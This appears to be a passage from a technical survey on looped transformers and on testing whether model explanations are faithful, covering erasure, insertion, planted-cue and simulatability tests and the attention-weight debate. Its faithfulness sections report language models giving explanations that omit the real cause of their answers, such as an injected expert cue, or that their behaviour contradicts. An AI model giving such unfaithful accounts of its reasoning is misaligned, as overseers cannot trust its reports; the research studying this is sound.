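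Some models combine both forms. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could start each token from the last state of the previous token instead of random numbers, which saved one or two passes per token without further training. Fan and colleagues' model, LOTUS, inserts a fixed number of unwritten positions after the question and refines them all at once by looping. With 3 billion parameters, it came within one percentage point of written reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems, and its reasoning was 2.5 times faster.

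### Inkling 2 Mini

With Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab brought looping to a model that people can run on a laptop. The loop contains 12 of the model's 24 layers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). A token goes through these 12 layers three times and the other 12 once, which makes 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer passes.

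The model is a mixture of experts: its layers contain many alternative groups of parameters and use only a few of them for each token. Thinking Machines Lab gives a total of 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active per token. The active count rises to 5.4 billion if parameters in the looped layers are counted once per pass, which is a better guide to the amount of computation.

The model completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, which is more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, an unlooped model with about five times as many active parameters.

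Thinking Machines Lab says that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis found that the model used about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same score, but little more than a third of the computation. Both can be true if the lab is comparing the model with itself running fewer loops. In a research version that can run different numbers of loops, the written reasoning did get shorter as the number of loops increased.

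### Reasoning and stored facts

The research version of Inkling 2 Mini uses the same parameters however many passes it makes, which allows a direct test of what extra passes contribute. Thinking Machines Lab measured the length of task the model could handle without writing any reasoning, based on the time a person would need. This rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, scores kept rising up to ten passes, twice the number used in training. Scores also rose on tests that require finding and connecting information in a very long text.

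Looping did not raise scores on tests of factual knowledge, because a model stores facts in its parameters and another pass through the same parameters adds no facts. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes the loop as making the model work as though it had more parameters, but this doesn't apply to the facts it stores. Inkling 2 Mini's factual accuracy is typical of models of its total size, and it compensates by searching for facts it hasn't stored.

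Geiping and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by training a second version of Huginn on the same data with only one pass through the middle block. The table compares the two models after 180 billion tokens of training.

| Test | Twin, 1 pass | Huginn, 1 pass | Huginn, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1.8% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Easier science exam questions (ARC-Easy) | 46.4% | 34.0% | 53.6% |
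| Recall of science facts (SciQ) | 73.2% | 54.1% | 80.6% |

Huginn was five times as accurate as its twin on mathematics, but only about a tenth better at recalling facts. The two models had the same training data and number of parameters, but Huginn did far more computation on every token. Comparing Huginn with itself after a single pass makes looping seem to help enormously with everything, including recall. That comparison is less fair, because Huginn was trained mostly with many passes and performs badly when stopped after one.

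Geiping and colleagues also gave Huginn a relevant fact before each question in a science test, which raised its score from 38.2% to 49.2%. They took this as a sign that the model reasons well but has memorised little. The evidence is weak, because several ordinary models gained as much when given the same facts.

One result seems to conflict with this. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) repeated middle layers in existing language models that had not been trained to loop. The largest gains, though still small, were on multiple-choice tests that demand a lot of knowledge, such as 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro for a model with 4 billion parameters. These questions usually require a model to combine or apply facts as well as recall them, so repeating layers may have helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

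In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task to show that looping also affects what a model can learn. Each prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 numbered points in shuffled order, and the model must follow the links from a given point for up to 15 hops. A block of four layers, looped eight times, learned the task in all five training runs. A model with 32 separate layers, which has the same effective depth but eight times the parameters, failed in all five. It succeeded in four out of five when the researchers lowered the learning rate, so looping made the solution easier to find but was not essential.

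The two models also solved the task differently. The looped model's state moved gradually through the intermediate points as it looped, while in the 32-layer model those points became detectable only in the last few layers. A step-by-step account would describe the looped model fairly well but misdescribe the 32-layer model, even when both gave the right answer.

### States that settle into a cycle

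The state of a looped transformer often stops changing significantly after a number of passes. For example, suppose the state is a single number and the shared block has two layers. The first adds the input, which is 1, and the second halves the result. From a starting state of 5, the layers produce 6, 3, 4, 2, 3, 1.5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, approaching a cycle of 2 after the first layer and 1 after the second. Each layer's output approaches its own fixed point, a value that, once reached, stays the same on every later pass. A starting state of −3 leads to the same cycle, but an input of 3 leads to a cycle of 6 and 3.

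Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in three of the four looped language models they studied, including Huginn. They ran each model for 128 passes on 256 mathematics problems and measured the distance between each layer's output and its value on the last pass. In the three models, this distance shrank quickly and each layer settled at a different point, so the state kept following the same closed path. The fourth model, Ouro, continued to drift.

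As a looped model's state settles, its attention weights settle too. A looped layer computes these weights from the state using the same parameters on every pass, and Blayney and colleagues proved that the weights change between passes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the state. Attention maps from late passes are therefore nearly identical, and most differences between passes occur early. It is also hard to tell from a settled state how the model reached it. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn ended up with the same behaviour when started from several different random states.

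Settling depends on supplying the input again on every pass. In the small example, a first layer that added nothing would let the state shrink to 0 whatever the input had been. Real transformer layers pose the opposite problem, because they add their output to the old state and nothing need shrink it. Blayney and colleagues describe the part of the update that can be written as a simple matrix multiplication as

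sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B e

The state can settle only if the spectral radius of A, which determines whether repeated multiplication by A grows or shrinks the state, is below 1. The spectral radius is 0.5 in the small example and was measured at 0.48 in a version of the language model Llama that researchers had converted to loop. If a model does not receive the input again on each loop, A leaves the old state unchanged and the spectral radius is exactly 1. Ouro does not receive the input again, which is consistent with its drift, although this simplified analysis does not strictly apply because Ouro also rescales its state.

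Geiping and colleagues had reported more elaborate behaviour in Huginn. For some tokens, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, the state followed an orbit from pass to pass. For others it moved steadily in one direction, which they thought the model might use to count its passes. Blayney and colleagues searched for such cases and found them in only about 0.02% of tokens, or 0.14% with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye, but orbits were rare under every setting they tried.

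Models that settle also work better when run for more passes than they had in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with at most 16 passes, then ran them for up to 128. The models differed in the factor applied to the old state when it carried over to the next pass. With a factor of 0.25, prediction quality held steady. With a factor of 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. Whether settling is good for reasoning is still an open question, since a model makes no further progress once its state stops changing.

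### Later loops that undo earlier ones

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) examines the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which finds correct solutions and then loses them. TRM has 7 million parameters and solves puzzles such as sudoku by repeatedly updating its state. Li and colleagues ran it for 72 updates, each equivalent to 26 layers, and decoded its answer after every update. It solved 62.2% of very hard sudokus after 18 updates but only 58.1% after 72.

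In the decoded grids, 20.9% of the empty cells that TRM had filled in correctly by update 36 changed to a wrong number at least once during the next 36 updates. TRM also lost whole solutions. Soon after it solved a puzzle, its state changed by only 3% per update, but the change then rose again to 10%. Thirty-six updates after solving a puzzle, TRM had lost 19.7% of its solutions. Li and colleagues call this "latent overthinking".

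They trace it to the rule that each update replaces the state entirely, so that one bad update can damage everything the model has worked out. Their remedy, InfiLoop, treats the new result zₜ as a proposal and moves the state only part of the way towards it:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

InfiLoop computes γₜ, a number between 0 and 1, by scoring the proposal against the accumulated weight of earlier proposals. Suppose one number in the state is 4, the proposal is 10 and γₜ is 0.1. The new value is then 4.6, whereas TRM would have switched to 10. In the same test, InfiLoop changed only 2.4% of its correct cells to a wrong number. It solved 90.9% of the puzzles by update 72, and it lost none of the puzzles that both models had solved in the first half of the run.

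Li and colleagues measured the overwriting in a tiny model trained on puzzles, so it may not occur in the same form in large language models. Ouro gets worse when it runs for more passes than in training, but nobody has shown that it overwrites correct intermediate results in this way. Where overwriting does happen, the timing of an explanation matters. A decoder applied to TRM's state just after it solves a puzzle would output a correct grid, but in about a fifth of cases the model's answer 36 updates later would be different.

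## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

An explanation of a model's decision implies what the model would have done in other circumstances. If a classifier named an oystercatcher because of its red bill, hiding the bill should make it less confident in that answer. Researchers test these implications because they don't know the model's true reasons and so can't compare the explanation with them. They do this by removing or editing part of the input, planting a known cause of the decision, asking an observer to predict the model's behaviour, or changing the explanation itself.

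### Erasing what the explanation names

Erasure tests suit explanations that pick out parts of the input, such as highlighted words or the bright area of a heat map. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that later studies still use. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the part that the explanation names:

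comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the real evidence lowers the model's confidence, and a low sufficiency score, because the evidence alone should support nearly the same answer. Suppose the bird classifier gives "oystercatcher" a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.85 with the bill hidden and to 0.30 with only the bill visible, so "because of the red bill" has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency score of 0.60. If the probability is 0.25 with the sand hidden and 0.80 with only the sand visible, "because of the wet sand" has scores of 0.65 and 0.10, both better than those for the bill.

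Some explanations give every word a score instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues erased the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings, since removing any words may lower a model's confidence. One of the methods they tested was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, against 0.081 for random rankings. Its sufficiency was 0.389, a smaller improvement over random rankings, which scored 0.487.

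Comprehensiveness can miss a cause when the input contains a substitute for it. If the classifier could recognise the bird equally well from its legs, hiding the bill would barely lower its confidence, even though the bill had contributed to the decision. In a recurrent attention model, hiding a patch may also change where the later glimpses land. The drop in confidence then reflects both the missing patch and the changed glimpses, unless the experimenter holds the glimpse locations fixed.

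A more general objection is that erased inputs are unlike any the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. An experimenter erases the only word by replacing it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model's output for that symbol, and therefore the erasure score, depends largely on the random initial values of the model's parameters.

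Their remedy is to train the model on erased inputs as well, by adding to each training batch a copy of every example with between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but it has to be done during training, so it doesn't help someone who wants to test a model that is already trained.

Other researchers erase the features that an explanation marks as important from the whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that this no longer tests the original model. The new model may also learn the task from redundant information left in the data, which would make a faithful explanation of the original model look unfaithful.

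### Editing the input

Explanations written as sentences are harder to test by erasure because they often contain words that the input does not. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead look for a word or short phrase that changes the model's answer when inserted into the input. If the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted text, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

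In one example, the model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the sentence neither followed from the description nor contradicted it, and its explanation was that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to a contradiction. The new explanation, that a man is not a tall person, did not mention the colour.

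Atanasova and colleagues tested four kinds of small language model on three datasets. In the worst case for each dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for 37% to 59% of the examples. A longer search for insertions would find more failures, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. An explanation that named that part would then fail the test despite being partly right.

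Another test checked whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the same answer, much as the sufficiency test does for highlighted words. One model had explained its answer by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. However, when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second sentence did follow from the first.

The insertion test has a loophole, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, describe. An explanation that copies out the entire input always mentions the inserted word, so it gets a perfect score without identifying any reason. Their answer is to include insertions that made no difference. Let I be 1 if an insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 otherwise. The score, called phi-CCT, is the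 correlation between the two:

phi-CCT = corr(E, I)

An explanation that copies the whole input scores zero on phi-CCT, because it mentions insertions that don't change the answer as often as those that do. But the score depends heavily on how many insertions change the answer. Suppose a model mentions 75% of the insertions that change its answer and 25% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, phi-CCT is 0.50. If only 2% do, it falls to 0.16, even though the model mentions both kinds at the same rates as before. Because random insertions rarely change answers, Siegel and colleagues propose another score, F-AUROC, that does not depend on this proportion. Across 75 language models, larger and more capable ones did better on every measure.

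But even large models failed on some examples. One with 72 billion parameters had to judge whether an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Adding the word "greyish" to a description of a building in the scene raised its probability for "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%, yet its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Few people would have guessed that "greyish" mattered, so a test limited to edits that seem important to people would have missed this failure.

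Researchers can also use the test as a training target. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed their answer. The models' Phi-CCT scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but only weakly, if at all, between inserted words and hints of a user's opinion, in either direction. A model with a high score may therefore have learned to report one kind of influence without being able to report its reasons in general.

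In another version of the test, the model edits the input itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten language models to change an input as little as possible so that their own prediction would change. Running each model on its edited input shows whether its prediction does change. Larger models succeeded substantially more often.

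### Planting a known cause

A researcher who plants a cause in the training data knows at least one thing that the explanation should mention. For example, the researcher could add a small blue square to every training photograph of an oystercatcher, then see whether the trained classifier's explanations mention the square. The classifier might not have learned to use the square, so the researcher would first have to check that removing it changes the classifier's answers.

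Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested explanations by planting a cause in the prompt. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This sentence made three language models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose the named option than they were without it. When they had to explain their answers, three of the four models in the full study gave the expert as the reason for at most 1.8% of questions, and the fourth did so for 6.4%.

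An omission shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not whether the model used the expert's opinion while writing it. Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the activations that showed which option the expert had named. In one model, this pattern identified that option very accurately, and altering the activations along it changed which words were likely to come next in the explanation. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of this effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the explanation used the expert's opinion, and does not rule out that it did, because the model could have used the opinion by another route.

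A model that reports a planted cause may still leave out others, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test also works only if the cue misleads the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models are misled less often as they improve, which leaves the test with little to measure.

### Predicting the model on new inputs

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model, a property called simulatability. The observer receives a question, the model's answer and a similar new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new one. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A is the observer's accuracy, the normalised gain is:

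normalised gain = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

Suppose an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%. That is an increase of 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A normalised gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one means that the explanation made predictions worse.

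The February 2026 study covered 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to resign. For most datasets, the researchers paired real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers, and the results are averaged over all five. Normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

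| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

The gain varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men, contradicting that explanation.

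Any sensible account of a task might help an observer, even if it did not describe this particular model. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. This drop is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about that model that other models' explanations lack. But another model's explanation still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so much of a high gain comes from reasons that different models share or find equally plausible.

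The score also depends on the observer. The two strongest observers gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained about 11 or 12. The score depends on the choice of new questions too. If every new photograph of an oystercatcher also shows a beach, an observer can predict the bird classifier's answers well from the explanation "because of the red bill", even though the classifier is using the sand.

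### Changing the explanation itself

Roy and colleagues distinguish two properties of a report z that a decoder produces from a model's state. Correlational faithfulness is how consistent the model's behaviour is with z. Causal faithfulness is how consistent the behaviour becomes with a different value, z′, when an experimenter substitutes it for z.

A decoder that runs beside the policy can have high correlational faithfulness even though its reports have no effect on what the agent does. The decoder computes its report from the model's state, z = g(m), and the model separately computes its policy from the same state, π = h(m). Suppose an agent is searching a house for a key, and its state records that the key is in the kitchen. The decoder reports "kitchen" and the agent walks to the kitchen. If the two agree in 95 of 100 searches, correlational faithfulness is high. The experimenter then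 changes the report to "bedroom". However accurate the decoder is, the agent still walks to the kitchen, because m has not changed and h does not take z as an input.

A report can be causally faithful only if it can affect the agent's later decisions. Roy and colleagues provide this link with a training method called Causal Self-Talk. They value causal faithfulness because an experimenter can check it while the agent is running, including in unfamiliar situations where an earlier correlation may no longer hold.

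A report can lack causal faithfulness and still be true, as when "kitchen" correctly described what guided the agent. Siegel and colleagues make a related distinction for language models, calling an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can meet this standard even though it cannot have influenced the answer. A causally faithful report can also be incomplete, because behaviour may have other causes that the report does not mention.

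### When tests disagree

Two tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this by constructing a small model with four input features. In the table, the paper's scores are rescaled so that the model gives its answer a probability of 1 when all four features are present.

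| Features named | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation that names features 2 and 3 scores best on sufficiency, while the one that names 3 and 4 scores best on comprehensiveness. Another test, infidelity, compares the importance an explanation gives each feature with the effect of removing that feature alone. Removing feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.60, far more than removing any other, so the explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best on this test, though it does worst on the other two. The tests disagree because the features interact, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

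Such conflicts also occur with real models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study of how many important words an experimenter must erase to change a decision. The explanations that did best on this measure could have the worst sufficiency scores.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that the tests disagree because they check different claims. Highlighting a set of words might mean that the decision depended on them or that they alone would have been enough. The explanation doesn't specify which, so the choice of test should depend on how people will use the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether the bird classifier will work in a meadow needs a test of what happens without the sand, such as comprehensiveness. But the intended use may not settle every choice. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed method for giving loan applicants the main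 reasons for their refusal, as US law requires, and found that the legal setting justified only some of the method's design choices.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that most tests may measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. The model's actual reasoning is usually unknown, so these tests change the input and compare outputs. Examining the activations is one way to avoid this problem, but Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels show that such evidence also needs careful controls.

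### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. One reason is that a model may give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single run is weak evidence. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect by collecting repeated answers from two models. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the explanations' shortfall from a perfect score. For Gemma 3 27B, it accounted for about a seventh.

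Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that small changes in wording, even a missing comma, can change a model's answer, so what looks like a change in reasoning may only be sensitivity to the prompt. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts on Qwen3-32B and found gains of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with differences within the margin of error. This suggests that their result doesn't depend on the prompt version, but they checked only one model and three datasets.

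The position paper's last objection concerns tests that alter the input. A language model may still predict that a review is positive after an experimenter deletes every opinion word, because it can rely on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer, or exploit patterns in artificial text. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that it can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation if removing the words marked as important does not change the prediction.

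Simulatability avoids much of this last problem when the new questions come from real records, as most did in Mayne and colleagues' study. It has mostly been useful for questions with a few fixed answers, and Mayne and colleagues regard extending it to free text as an open problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in plausibility and faithfulness. They would prefer to judge self-explanations by whether the explanations also help people act well, but they agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

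## Whether attention weights explain a recurrent model's decision

Attention models produce their weights without an extra module, and by the late 2010s researchers often presented these weights as the reason for a model's decision. In 2019 a dispute began over whether this was justified, mostly concerning text classifiers of a single design. In these classifiers, an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps, processes a text in both directions and produces a state hₜ for each word. The model then computes a weight αₜ for each state and derives its decision from the weighted sum of the states. A heat map of the weights highlights some words, and readers naturally take those words to be the reasons for the decision.

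### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different output.

For the first property, they compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For LSTM models on a range of classification and question-answering tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings put about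 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement with deletion was about as weak, with an average τ between 0.05 and 0.44.

Gradients are also an imperfect measure of which words matter to a model, as Jain and Wallace concede, and the many unimportant words add noise to any ranking. But on nearly all the datasets, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. The weak agreement between attention and gradients also depended on the LSTM. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

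"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether changing a trained model's attention weights would change its output if the model's states stayed the same. One test shuffled the weights at random. Another searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the model's output was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The substitute weights highlighted "was", and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. When the model had detected diabetes, changing the weights did change its output.

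The film review shows that the output hardly depended on which states received the weight. The word "waste" may still have mattered, because it stayed in the review throughout, and the state at "was" could have contained the information that the reviewer thought the film was a waste of time.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the states by their effect on the decision. They left aside how each state relates to its word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the decision changed. In the models that weighted whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, as it should if the ranking is right. But for 84% to 90% of documents neither erasure changed the decision, even though these models typically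 weighted ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several places.

They then erased states one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the decision changed. Ordering the states by gradient usually changed the decision after fewer erasures. In every model with an encoder (the layers that turn words into states), the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. The attention order still often did better than a random one, so the weights contained some information about importance, but they were a poor guide to the smallest set of states that the decision needed.

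### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the rest. They objected that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights separately for each text with substitutes that no model had produced. They also argued that a decision can have more than one explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first.

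Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every state the same weight. They measured performance with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news-sorting task. If a model does equally well without learned weights, shuffling them will naturally make little difference, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from the argument.

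Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between copies, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. For short film reviews, the weights were similar across copies.

They argued that a fairer test would be to train a whole second model to give the same outputs as the first with attention weights as different as possible. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. On all four remaining datasets, the second model reached a divergence above 0.4 with almost no loss of F1. The text-by-text search had achieved more divergence for the same change in output, so it had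 exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, although the second model showed that they can still vary substantially.

In the last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the alternative weights were useful. They built a simple network that processes each word without its context, and supplied it with attention weights from outside the network. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
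|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned for itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out words that are informative about the label. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a measure of importance "which is not model-dependent", so it is limited evidence of faithfulness. A word can be useful to classifiers in general even if this particular LSTM would have given the same output with the attention weight on other words.

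The bottom row is stronger evidence against attention maps than its place in the argument suggests. The LSTM in that row did clearly worse than the ordinary one on diabetes, with an F1 of 0.690, but about as well on the other three tasks. It computed its attention weights with its own trained parameters. On the film reviews, a heat map of those weights would have directed a reader to words that give little indication of the label. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such models should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights cautious, but they think attention may still provide plausible explanations, which people would have to judge.

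### Why recurrent encoders make weights interchangeable

The two sets of results fit together once one looks at what the weights multiply. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that the score behind the decision is itself a weighted average. If w is the list of numbers that the model uses to turn the summed states into a score, then, apart from a constant,

score = w · Σₜ αₜhₜ = Σₜ αₜ(w · hₜ)

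Each state has its own score, w · hₜ, and the attention weights only determine how these scores are averaged. If the scores are nearly equal, changing the weights hardly changes the average.

Suppose two words have the states (1.0, 0.2) and (0.98, 0.22), and w is (1, −1). The first state's score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the second's is 0.98 − 0.22 = 0.76. With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model's score is 0.64 + 0.152 = 0.792. Swapping the weights reverses the heat map but lowers the score by only 3%, to 0.16 + 0.608 = 0.768. No choice of attention weights could move the score outside the range from 0.76 to 0.8.

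Recurrent encoders tend to produce states like these. The LSTM computes each state from the current word and the previous state, and because it runs in both directions, every state can contain information from the entire text. Tutek and Šnajder plotted the individual scores for a sentence from a film review and found that the states of most words, including neutral ones, would each have produced nearly the same prediction on their own. The classifier is trained only to predict the final label, which doesn't require it to keep the words' states distinct.

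Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the similarity directly using conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text. Conicity is 1 when all the states point in the same direction. LSTM states had a conicity of 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, whereas vectors pointing in random directions had 0.02 to 0.30. They also found that punctuation received 23% to 34% of the total attention weight on three datasets, though it made up only about 11% of the tokens. A high weight on a full stop may fairly accurately show where the model got its summary of the sentence, even though a full stop looks absurd as a reason for the decision.

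Serrano and Smith found that the decision changed after far fewer erasures with an encoder that mixes in only the two nearest words on each side than with a recurrent one. With no encoder it changed even sooner, and erasing in order of attention weight then worked about as well as erasing in order of gradient, or better. Adding recurrent layers seems to make the decision depend less on the attention weights. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights in a classifier of long film reviews, F1 fell by 13.4 percentage points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, although they regard these figures as preliminary.

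### Training states to stay distinct

If similar states are the trouble, a designer can train the model to keep them apart. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state ĥₜ the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier states, h̄:

hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ · h̄) / (h̄ · h̄)] h̄

In the two-word example, the only earlier state is (1.0, 0.2). The fraction is 1.024/1.04, about 0.985, and the subtraction leaves roughly (−0.005, 0.023) as the second state, with a score of −0.028. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 now give a score of 0.634, and swapping them gives 0.138. Their Diversity LSTM is less strict. It keeps the update rule and adds conicity to the loss, so that training favours states that differ.

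The Diversity LSTM's conicity was between 0.04 and 0.24. Punctuation's share of the attention weight fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. Erasing states in order of attention changed the decision sooner on several datasets. The correlation between attention and gradients rose by an average of 65%, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models kept most of their accuracy. The largest loss was on questions about news articles, where the ordinary LSTM answered 63.1% correctly, the Diversity LSTM 58.2% and the Orthogonal LSTM 54.3%. Fifteen computer science graduates comparing heat maps preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the task, but this is evidence only of plausibility.

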